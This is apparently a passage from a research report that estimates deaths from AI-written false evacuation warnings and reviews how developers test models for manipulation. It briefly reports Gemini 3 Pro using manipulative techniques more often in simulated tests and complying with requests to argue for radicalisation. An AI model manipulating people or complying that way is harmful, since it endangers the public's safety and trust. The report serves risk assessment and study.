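The largest numbers are the least useful for this purpose. French, Hulse and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, predicted 12,000 excess deaths across the United States two weeks after intensive care units reached 75 percent of capacity, and 80,000 after they passed 100 percent. Those totals include deaths that the virus would have caused even if hospitals had not been strained, and French and colleagues say that full beds are a marker of wider problems, not a direct cause. Their type of statistical model also normally assumes that deaths rise faster as occupancy increases. *Construction of a demand and capacity model for intensive care* estimated no excess deaths in England while capacity held and between 49,178 and 103,735 in a pessimistic scenario. But it calculates the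 deaths that would follow from a breach of capacity, so it can't test whether harm begins there. It does suggest that a health system can have more than one limit, because small overloads cause harm mainly through shortages in intensive care and large ones mainly through shortages on ordinary wards.

The most detailed evidence on roads is the regulator's simulation of three typical nuclear sites. At the small site, extra traffic made no difference even when everyone in the surrounding ring left. At the medium site, the roads were congested from the start, and a 40 percent shadow evacuation added 17 minutes to the time needed to clear 90 percent of the ten-mile zone. The large site, with 162,500 cars leaving the zone itself, came closest to the example.

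| Extra cars from outside the zone | Time to clear 90% of the zone | Added minutes per 1,000 further cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 h 32 min | |
| 30,000 | 4 h 40 min | 0.3 |
| 45,000 | 4 h 56 min | 1.1 |
| 60,000 | 5 h 21 min | 1.7 |

Delay per car rose about sixfold. The curve is nearly flat at first and then steepens without a sharp corner, so the example's function is a reasonable simplification. Each time in the table is the average of only four simulation runs, so small differences between rows may be noise.

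The extra cars delayed some people more than others. At least half of the people in the zone got out before the extra traffic had any effect. People within two miles of the plant, who would usually be in the most danger, took only two minutes longer with 60,000 extra cars than with none. If a gas cloud had threatened only that area, the extra cars might have killed nobody. The example's function doesn't account for where people are and gives every departure above 100,000 the same effect.

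Capacity also depends on how much time people have to leave. At the large site, about 32,000 cars an hour left the zone on average, so the example's 50,000 cars would need a little over an hour and a half. If the gas arrived in 45 minutes, the roads could carry only about 50,000 people, fewer than the baseline of 60,000.

Real evacuations seem to have gone better than simulated ones at crowded sites. NRC staff reviewed two studies covering more than 60 large American evacuations since 1998, in which over 12 million people left, and concluded that shadow evacuations had no significant effect on the traffic of people who had to leave. However, according to the 2020 study, emergency staff often see shadow evacuations but don't try to count them, so the conclusion rests more on impressions than on measured traffic. The same study describes congestion before Hurricane Rita in 2005 so bad that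 many people gave up and went home. It attributes this to evacuation orders that led people to think they were in the danger area, so it doesn't count Rita as a shadow evacuation. For this example, Rita is still evidence that an exaggerated sense of danger can fill a road network.

Officials may be able to add road capacity. *The impact of shadow evacuation on evacuation time estimates* lists measures such as using both sides of a road for outbound traffic. But when the NRC study simulated police directing traffic at junctions, more cars got through each junction, only to join queues further along, and the evacuation tended to take longer.

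### Four deaths in Xiangshui

We can check the number of deaths per departure against an actual false alarm. In February 2011, a rumour that a chemical plant was leaking gas and about to explode spread at night through four townships in Xiangshui County, eastern China. More than 10,000 people fled, according to China Daily's *Blast rumor raises public safety concern* (2011). A motor tricycle carrying more than 20 of them fell into a river, and four died.

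That is at most 0.4 deaths per 1,000 departures, compared with the one per 1,000 that the example assumes above capacity. Shine's *4 killed after explosion rumor leads to panic* reports that tens of thousands fled, which would make the rate 0.2 or less. A single accident is a poor basis for a rate, and because there was no gas, the deaths don't include anyone trapped in its path.

If deaths rose in a straight line at 0.4 per 1,000 from the first departure, the high campaign would give an M of 1.58 with a baseline of 60,000 and 1.52 with 99,500. The central campaign would give 1.00 with both. Closeness to capacity would hardly matter, because every car would do the same damage. An assessor therefore needs to know the baseline precisely only if the line bends.

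Xiangshui also shows how a rumour can overload phones. One villager told reporters that many people were making calls as they ran, that there was no signal, and that he could not make an emergency call. In a real release, someone who never heard the rumour could die because a call was blocked. This is one person's account, and nobody reported how many calls failed, so it is a reason to add a second harm function to the estimate but provides no numbers for it.

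M cannot be used for Xiangshui. There was no explosion, so the harm without the rumour was zero, and multiplying zero by any M would not give the four deaths. When the event is a hoax, an assessor has to count the deaths directly.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The high case has 72,000 times as many extra departures as the low one. That is the range if all four inputs are at their lowest or highest values together. If the inputs vary independently, such coincidences are rare, and a fairer range comes from combining the ratios on a log scale. Each ratio is an input's high value divided by its low value:

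combined range = exp √[(ln 60)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 60)² + (ln 5)²] ≈ 480

Each squared term is that input's contribution to the variance, the usual measure of spread.

| Input | High ÷ low | Share of the variance | Combined range if this input were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 60 | 44% | about 100-fold |
| Surviving share | 60 | 44% | about 100-fold |
| Social multiplier | 5 | 7% | about 390-fold |
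| Laboratory effect | 4 | 5% | about 410-fold |

The persuasion experiments measure the laboratory effect, but measuring it perfectly would narrow the range only from about 480-fold to about 410-fold. Knowing both reach and surviving share would narrow it to about eightfold. Because all eight of their strategies worked about equally well, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI may be getting people to engage at all.

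The estimate that the laboratory effect accounts for 5 percent of the variance depends on a generous assumption, that an evacuation effect lies between 5 and 20 points because effects on petitions and donations do. If the evacuation effect could be as low as half a point, the laboratory effect would account for 27 percent of the variance and the combined range would be about 1,200-fold. A study of something closer to leaving home might reduce that uncertainty, but another petition study would not.

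The inputs may also not be independent, since a frightening event could raise both reach and surviving share. The combined range would be about 4,700-fold if the two always rose and fell together, and about eightfold if they exactly offset each other. They may partly offset each other, since a conversation holds people's attention better than a broadcast but reaches far fewer people.

On a log scale, the midpoint of the low and high cases is about 670 extra departures. This is lower than the central case, mainly because the specialists' median of 14 percent is nearer the top of their range than the bottom. A 480-fold range centred on that midpoint runs from about 30 to about 15,000 extra departures. Across that range, M is 1.00 with a baseline of 60,000 and runs from 1.00 to 1.14 with a baseline of 99,500.

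Suppose each input's range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on the log scale. With a baseline of 60,000, there is then about a 1 in 70 chance that the campaign fills the roads. The most likely number of extra deaths is zero, but deaths in those rare cases are high enough to raise the average to about 0.9 per campaign. This average depends heavily on the shape of the curve far from its centre, where there are no data. Even so, a planner can agree that M will almost certainly be 1.00 and still have reason to spend money preparing for the small chance that it won't be.

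### What the product leaves out

Multiplying reach by effect assumes that the people a campaign reaches are as easy to move as the average person, and they may not be. In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Suppose that half the city is alarmed, and that a message moves 18 in every 100 alarmed people and 2 in every 100 of the others. The average effect is then 10 points, the example's central estimate. If nine out of ten people who see the message are alarmed, because they were looking for news, the effect on those reached is 16.4 points. If only one in ten is alarmed, the effect is 3.6 points. The first figure is nearly five times the second, a wider gap than the example's whole range for the laboratory effect.

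The product also leaves out time, so it doesn't account for any response by officials. In the high case, imitation multiplies 36,000 direct departures by five. If each round of copying takes ten minutes and a convincing denial stops it after half an hour, imitation multiplies them by only about three. About 106,000 extra people then leave instead of 180,000, and M falls from 2.40 to 1.66.

Xiangshui is a fair test of whether denials work that quickly, and the evidence is mixed. The county government began denying the rumour at about 6 a.m. by text message, radio, television and websites, and China Daily reports that people started going home shortly afterwards. But one villager had woken to people running in the street at about 3 a.m., so the denial came hours after the panic began. According to Shine, the government said most people were already home by 6 a.m. If so, they may have gone back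 because nothing had exploded. Many villagers doubted the denial, and one said he had smelled something pungent that morning.

A constant multiplier is wrong if the city has a tipping point like the one in Granovetter's model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine campaigns in ten each cause 1,400 extra departures and the tenth starts a cascade in which half the city leaves. With a baseline of 60,000, M is 1.00 for the nine and 5.6 for the tenth. The average is 1.46, which none of the ten campaigns would produce.

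The population of 1,000,000 is probably also too large. The NRC study assumed that at most 40 percent of people outside an evacuation zone could join a shadow evacuation on a winter weekday, because pupils and government staff would stay unless ordered to leave and about 8 percent of residents can't leave without help. Applying that limit to the example would cut every value of A by more than half. The limit would be higher at night, when the people of Xiangshui fled.

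### How much of the harm is due to AI

So far the example has treated the campaign as a whole. To find AI's added share, an assessor has to compare the campaign with what people could have done without AI, or with a rumour that would have spread anyway. The table uses the example's harm function. Its death figures include only deaths caused by the public's reaction, not the 100 caused by the chemical.

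| Situation | Deaths without AI | Deaths with AI | AI's added share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central inputs, baseline 60,000, AI doubles reach from 2.5% to 5% | 0 | 0 | None |
| Central inputs, baseline 99,500, AI doubles reach from 2.5% to 5% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 78% |
| Central inputs, baseline 99,500, AI raises the laboratory effect from 10 to 16 points | 0.9 | 1.7 | 48% |
| High inputs, baseline 99,500, AI doubles reach from 15% to 30% | 89.5 | 179.5 | 50% |
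| High inputs, baseline 60,000, but a rumour without AI has already reached 90% of the city | 500 | 518 | 3% |

The six-point rise in the third row is roughly the AI's lead over professional canvassers in getting people to donate anything to charity. This is a generous estimate for a short alert, because that lead came from long conversations.

AI can account for a large share of the added deaths even when there are very few of them. In the second row its share is 78 percent, but that is 0.7 of a death. The share is high because 500 of the smaller campaign's 700 departures still fit on the roads, while all 700 that AI adds are above capacity. An assessor should report the number of deaths along with the share.

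In the last row, the rumour alone makes 540,000 people leave on top of the 60,000. The AI campaign reaches a random 30 percent of residents, but nine out of ten of them have already heard the story, and the example assumes hearing it again has no effect. Only 3 percent of the city hears it for the first time from the campaign, which leads to 18,000 more departures. M for the AI campaign is 1.03, compared with 2.40 in a city with the same baseline and no rumour.

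Xiangshui suggests that, even without AI, a rumour can get almost as many people to flee as any message could. Police investigated three people for spreading the rumour there, one of them a worker at a chemical plant. An explosion had killed eight people at the industrial park in 2007, and a chlorine leak had poisoned more than 30 less than three months before the rumour. "No matter whether it is a rumor or not, we run," one villager said. Residents were so ready to leave that a better-written message could hardly have persuaded many more of them to go.

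Campaigns without AI can also reach many people when they have time. Chen and colleagues cite YouTube's estimate that a month of unskippable adverts would reach 42 million people, about 16 percent of American adults, which is three times the example's central reach. An attacker exploiting a gas leak doesn't have a month, so if AI adds much in such a case, it will probably be through speed, in places where no rumour has started and the roads are nearly full.

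## What AI assessments measure now and how the missing quantities could be measured

Before releasing a model, some AI companies test whether it can manipulate people. These tests mostly measure the laboratory effect, d, which is already one of the better-known inputs, so they do little to replace the assumptions in the worked example.

### How companies and regulators define the risk

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. A model reaches the harmful manipulation level, introduced in September 2025, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations as people interact with it, and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow. Google defines additional harm as harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, so the level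 concerns what AI adds to a campaign rather than the whole campaign.

The definition fits a crisis campaign poorly because it requires people to interact with the model, whereas a false evacuation warning may be a single text message that AI wrote and someone else sent. Google also recommends only moderate protection against theft of a model at this level, because society can defend itself against manipulation and because of the "lower velocity of harm scenarios". Slower harm is a sensible assumption for months of political persuasion, but a false warning during a chlorine leak could fill the roads within an hour.

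In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of "tracked" levels, meant to catch significant harm that falls short of severe. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and AI systems that undermine human control, but not manipulation. A campaign that added a few dozen deaths to an industrial accident could fall into this gap. Google calls its treatment of manipulation exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

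OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from its Preparedness Framework, a similar document that had originally tracked it alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The same revision limited the framework to risks that meet several conditions, including that the harm be measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow changes in public opinion arguably fail the last condition. Deaths on a blocked road would meet it, though a developer would still struggle to measure them in advance.

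In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models should assess, and its description of that risk covers attempts to distort the behaviour of large populations. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like the Act, defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. A crisis campaign fits the code's description much better than Google's, but companies still have to work out how to estimate the harm.

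### What Google's results can support

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people in Britain. Of these, 421 talked to a model that was told to win them over and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards. To measure behaviour, Google asked people to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures but did not differ significantly from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that neither result was near the alert threshold.

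The test was too small to reliably detect modest effects. If a quarter of people would sign a petition after reading the cards, a study of this size would usually miss an effect smaller than about 11 percentage points, and the worked example's central laboratory effect was 10 points. Even with 421 people for each model, the study would usually miss a difference of less than about 8 points between two models. The newer model could therefore be noticeably more persuasive even though Google found no significant difference.

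Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a single figure for manipulation, a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The odds of a person's belief changing were 3.6 times as high after talking to the AI as after reading flashcards. If 5 in every 100 people change their minds after reading the flashcards, about 16 would after talking to the AI, an increase of 11. If 25 change their minds after the flashcards, about 55 would after talking to the AI, an increase of 30. The model card doesn't give the percentage for the flashcard group, so an assessor can't tell which example is closer. It also doesn't give the odds ratio that would raise an alert. Because 3.6 is the largest of several ratios, it probably exaggerates the typical effect, and it applies to beliefs, not actions.

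Google does more to estimate harm in other areas than it does for manipulation. For chemical and biological weapons, it used published research, case studies and expert surveys to estimate the expected harm in particular scenarios, while warning that the estimates were highly uncertain. For cyberattacks, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked one or two experts on each attack what every phase had cost. For manipulation, it chose high-risk subjects that its own experts judged "least remote" and published no estimate of harm. The cyber method could be adapted to manipulation by asking experts to estimate, for a past rumour or evacuation, how many people heard the message, how many acted on it and how much damage resulted.

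Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 of its 217 pages to harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate headings for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm, but none for manipulation. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report, the blogger thezvi found it frustrating that he often couldn't tell what the scores meant. He was writing about the whole report, but an odds ratio without a baseline is a good example of the problem.

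### Tests on simulated people

Some tests involve no human participants. In one of Google's, a chatbot plays a user who has to make a decision, and Google counts how often the tested model uses manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to persuade. Google found no evidence that using them more often made Gemini 3 Pro more effective with real people, and says the test does not show whether the techniques work.

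Related tests measure whether a model will agree to persuade at all. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for things such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. An attacker needs only one willing model, so refusals by the others reduce AI's added share only if the willing one is worse or harder to get. A false evacuation warning is also much harder for a model to refuse than an argument for terrorism, because its text may be identical to that of a real warning.

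The advantage of simulated people is that researchers can frighten them without hurting anyone. But a simulated resident has no children to collect and can't see the neighbours loading their car. Akbulut and colleagues point out that such tests are only as good as the simulation. Researchers can check simulated answers against survey answers, as the study of a simulated bank run did, but that shows only that the simulation predicts what people say. Simulation may be most useful for choosing which few of a thousand possible messages to test on real volunteers.

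### Should developers estimate harm at all?

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) discuss a proposal to define danger thresholds by the likelihood and impact of harm instead of by what a model can do. They object that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions and tend to give "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear threshold. The worked example supports their objection, since the top of its combined range was 480 times the bottom.

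A capability threshold depends on these assumptions too. Whoever decides that an odds ratio of 3.6 is acceptable and some higher one is not has implicitly assumed how many people a campaign could reach and how many would act. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that capability thresholds can include an unstated tolerance for risk. It seems better to write the assumptions down, even if the resulting range is too wide to serve as a threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "downstream impact assessment, risk analysis and prediction" as a research priority separate from the evaluation of AI systems, which suggests that its contributors see estimating harm as unfinished work.

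Fact-checkers have come closest to assessing the harm from actual AI falsehoods. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 false items that the charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 46 could cause or contribute to specific harm. Of the other 66, they ruled out 17 because the claim was only narrowly inaccurate, 19 because the subject didn't matter, 24 because too few people believed the claim, and 6 because the people who believed it lacked the means or motivation to act on it.

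This method covers roughly the same questions as the formula for A, and it could work for a rumour in an emergency. But the researchers judged potential harm and did not count actions. Fact-checkers had also selected the items, so 46 out of 112 is not the share of all AI falsehoods that are dangerous. Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the items. The eight kinds of harm the researchers identified include serious social unrest, but not unnecessary evacuations or bank runs.

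### Counting who saw the message

To estimate reach, r, an assessor needs to know how many different people near an emergency saw a false message before they had to decide what to do. Social media companies have most of the records needed. Chatbot companies could count how many people in the area asked whether to leave and check what answers they got. Outsiders normally see only total views. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that their 112 items had tens of millions of views across Britain, but that total doesn't show how many people saw an item in time to act on it.

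A survey soon after the event would be a cheap substitute. If 5 percent of a random sample of 1,000 residents had seen the message, the true figure would probably lie between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. The worked example's range for reach was 0.5 to 30 percent, so even one ordinary survey would narrow it greatly.

Surveys rely on memory, and some people will confuse the false message with an official one or remember seeing it earlier than they did. Those who fled may also be more willing to reply, as may have happened in Graniteville. Company records avoid these problems, but an account isn't always one person, a post on a screen may go unread, and messages forwarded privately or read aloud to a neighbour may leave no usable record. Using both sources for the same emergency would show how inaccurate each one is.

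### Drills and bank-run games

Staged emergencies can show what people do under pressure. The best model is the study in which a robot guided volunteers through a smoky building, but it had no group that faced the smoke without a robot. A new version could send one group a short AI-written message on their phones naming the wrong exit, a second group a human-written message naming the same exit, and a third group no message.

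Such a study wouldn't need many people if the effect is large. Detecting a rise from 10 to 30 percent in the share who take the wrong exit would take about 65 people in each group, while detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent would take about 700. The weakness is that volunteers may trust a university not to put them in danger, and walking out of an unfamiliar building is much easier than leaving home. Virtual reality would allow more volunteers and more frightening scenes, but the volunteers would know that the danger isn't real.

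Economists already study bank runs using games with real money. Each player has a deposit and either withdraws it or leaves it to earn more, and those who wait lose if too many others withdraw. Garratt and Keister (2009), in *Bank Runs as Coordination Failures*, found that runs were rare when players knew how many people would be forced to withdraw, but frequent when that number was uncertain. Players also ran more often when they had several chances to withdraw. Both findings matter for rumours, which make depositors less certain about what others will do, while mobile banking gives them repeated chances to withdraw.

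Researchers could add a rumour to the game and vary how many players see it. They could then measure how strongly each player responds to other players' withdrawals, which is J in the social multiplier formula. Experimental economists generally don't lie to participants, but they could truthfully announce that some messages are false. The games use small sums and clear rules, whereas a real depositor may have a month's rent at stake and not know how many withdrawals the bank can survive.

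### Testing the same message in a survey and in a town

No study in the persuasion literature directly measures the surviving share, f, for an emergency message. Comparing published nudges with government ones gave an f of 16 percent, but the messages differed between the two sets, and journals had favoured large effects. A paired trial would avoid both problems. Suppose a town wants people living near a chemical plant to sign up for emergency alerts. It sends a truthful message to a random half of them, and researchers show the same message to a random half of a paid online panel of similar people. Everyone in both groups can sign up, and f is the message's effect on sign-ups in the town divided by its effect in the panel.

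Biosecurity researchers have a similar problem, since a model's written answers may not show whether it would help anyone do laboratory work. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes a randomised trial in which Panoplia Laboratories compared novices doing physical laboratory tasks with AI help to novices doing them with only the internet. A paired trial of safety messages would be cheaper and much less sensitive.

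The main difficulty is the number of people. The table assumes that a quarter of residents would sign up without the message and that the survey effect is 10 points. The values of f are the highest, median and lowest answers from the twelve specialists Chen and colleagues asked.

| Surviving share, f | Effect in the town | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 points | about 830 |
| 14% | 1.4 points | about 15,300 |
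| 1% | 0.1 points | about 3 million |

A trial with 15,000 people per group could therefore distinguish the specialists' median answer from their highest. If their lowest answer is right, the trial could not measure f, but it would show that f is well below 14 percent, which is nearly as useful for estimating M.

The result would also come from a calm week. In a real emergency, f might be higher because people are looking for instructions, or lower because a false message has to compete with sirens and police. Residents may also trust a message from their own town hall more than an anonymous one. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing several senders, including ones residents don't know, as long as every message is true.

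### Randomising whole towns

The largest experiment on how actions spread took place on Facebook on the day of the 2010 American congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, showed most users a reminder to vote that included pictures of friends who had said they had voted. They estimated that the reminder directly caused about 60,000 people to vote and caused another 280,000 to vote through their friends. That gives an s of about 5.7, above the high case in the worked example.

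The estimate is less reliable than the number of participants suggests. The researchers randomised individuals, not groups of friends. The effect on each friend was a small fraction of a percentage point, which they multiplied across millions of friendships, so a small error in that effect would change the total a lot. Voting is also an easy action that most people already approve of.

Randomising towns would measure spread more directly. In some towns nobody would receive the message, and in others a random half would. Residents who didn't get the message in the second kind of town can have changed their behaviour only because of others. In the multiplier formula, their chance of acting rises by J times the town's average rise, so

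J = rise among people who did not get the message / average rise in the town

In the earlier example, with J at 0.9, these rises were 9 and 10 points. With J at 0.5, the same message would produce rises of 1 and 2 points.

Towns differ for other reasons too, which makes the smaller rise hard to detect. If the share of people who take the action normally varies between towns with a standard deviation of 5 points, researchers would need only about 5 towns of each kind to detect the 9-point rise but about 400 to detect the 1-point rise. An assessor could therefore use such a trial to learn whether a town is close to a tipping point, which is the most important thing to know, but could rarely use it to distinguish a moderate multiplier from none. If J depends on how alarmed people are, a trial of sign-ups for alerts would also underestimate J for an evacuation.

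### Deaths per departure

Estimating the harm function requires records from real emergencies of how many cars were on each road each hour, how many people crashed or were trapped, how full the hospitals were, and how fast money left the banks. Researchers have already used hospital records to find the level at which crowding starts to kill patients. American officials have rarely counted the people who evacuated without being told to, so evacuation deaths are recorded but the death rate usually can't be calculated.

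A single event gives only a rough estimate of deaths per departure. In Xiangshui, four people died when more than 10,000 fled a false rumour. Given chance variation, four deaths could occur when the expected toll is anywhere from about 1 to 10, so with 10,000 departures the true rate could be 0.1 to 1 per 1,000. The worked example assumed the upper end of this range once roads are full. To estimate the rate to within about 20 percent, researchers would need data covering around 100 deaths, or about 250,000 departures at the Xiangshui rate.

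Pooling that many departures means combining hurricanes, rumours and chemical leaks in countries with very different roads, so the average might describe none of them well. Traffic records would still be worth collecting, even from departures in which nobody died, because they would show whether delays rise sharply once the roads are full.

### What false alarms can measure

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent an alert to phones across the state, warning of an incoming ballistic missile and telling people to take shelter. The agency sent a correction to the same phones 38 minutes later. Researchers can therefore study a whole state that faced the same false message, with known start and end times.

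The false alert in Hawaii is closer to the campaign, in the extreme case where an attacker controls the official warning system. It can't be used to measure the baseline reaction, B, because there was no real crisis. Researchers could estimate how many people such a campaign could prompt to act by comparing road sensor data or anonymous phone locations from that morning with those from other Saturdays. The estimate would apply to an order to take shelter on an island, not to an order to drive out of a city.

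The best source for B is a real accident without a campaign, and the October 2026 explosion in Toledo could provide one. Researchers could ask residents between one and three miles from the tank whether they left, and what they had heard when they did. If a fifth had left, a survey of 1,000 people there would give the share to within about 2.5 percentage points. That would be useful to planners, but in the worked example's city of a million the margin of error would be about 25,000 people either way, far more than the 1,400 departures the central campaign caused. Traffic counts could give a more precise total, but they can't separate people who fled from people going to work.

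### Scoring the experts

Where there are no data, assessors can ask experts, and the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for finding out which experts estimate best. Each expert gives ranges instead of single numbers, both for the real question and for a set of test questions whose answers only the organisers know. Experts whose ranges on the test questions contain the right answer about as often as they should, without being too wide to be useful, get more weight in the final estimate.

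The twelve specialists' estimates of the surviving share were not checked against known results. Forecasts of the results of government nudge trials were, and the median forecast was nearly three times the true effect. If the specialists overestimated by the same factor, their median of 14 percent would fall to about 5 percent, and the worked example's central campaign would cause about 490 extra departures instead of 1,400.

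That correction is a guess, since the two groups answered different questions. The same problem limits Cooke's method, because someone who predicts the effects of nudges accurately may predict evacuations badly. The test questions therefore need to be about real emergencies, such as how many people left a particular town. Few such figures exist, which is another reason to collect them.

### Obstacles common to every design

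The most direct experiment would be to send a false warning to some towns and not others, but no ethics committee should approve it, because people could die on the roads. Akbulut and colleagues used small losses as a stand-in for real harm, partly because a small harm to each person can add up to a large one for society. This is reasonable for scams but less helpful for evacuations, where the harm per person may be zero until the roads fill up.

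Publishing the results is also risky, because a trial that identifies the sentence most likely to make people leave their homes would help anyone planning a false alarm as well as emergency services. Researchers could publish the size of the effects and share the wording only with officials.

Crises are too rare to measure M by comparing those with a campaign to those without one. Suppose two thirds of otherwise similar crises have death tolls within a factor of 2.7 of the typical toll. Detecting an M of 1.2 would then take about 480 crises with a campaign and 480 without one. Even an M of 2 would take about 33 of each. The British researchers who collected AI-related cases found 15 major ones in a year and a half, and those ranged from riots to wars. M therefore has to be estimated from its parts, even though each part adds uncertainty.

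Officials deny the rumours that spread fastest, so a campaign that seems harmless in the records may be one that a police denial stopped in time. Researchers can't withhold a denial from half a city to measure its effect, but they can record the exact minute of each denial and compare rumours that officials answered in ten minutes with those that took an hour. Officials probably answer rumours sooner when they are easy to disprove, as with the Liverpool driver, so the comparison would overstate the effect of fast denials.

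The obstacle specific to AI is that models change faster than studies finish. Google released results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. In the comparison of AI with human experts, the last follow-up came a median of ten months after the conversations, and by then a developer may well have replaced the model. This mostly affects measurements of the laboratory effect and of the part of reach that depends on AI's speed. Measurements of how neighbours copy one another, how many people flee without a campaign and how many cars a road can carry would remain useful for much longer, because these do not depend on which model wrote the message.
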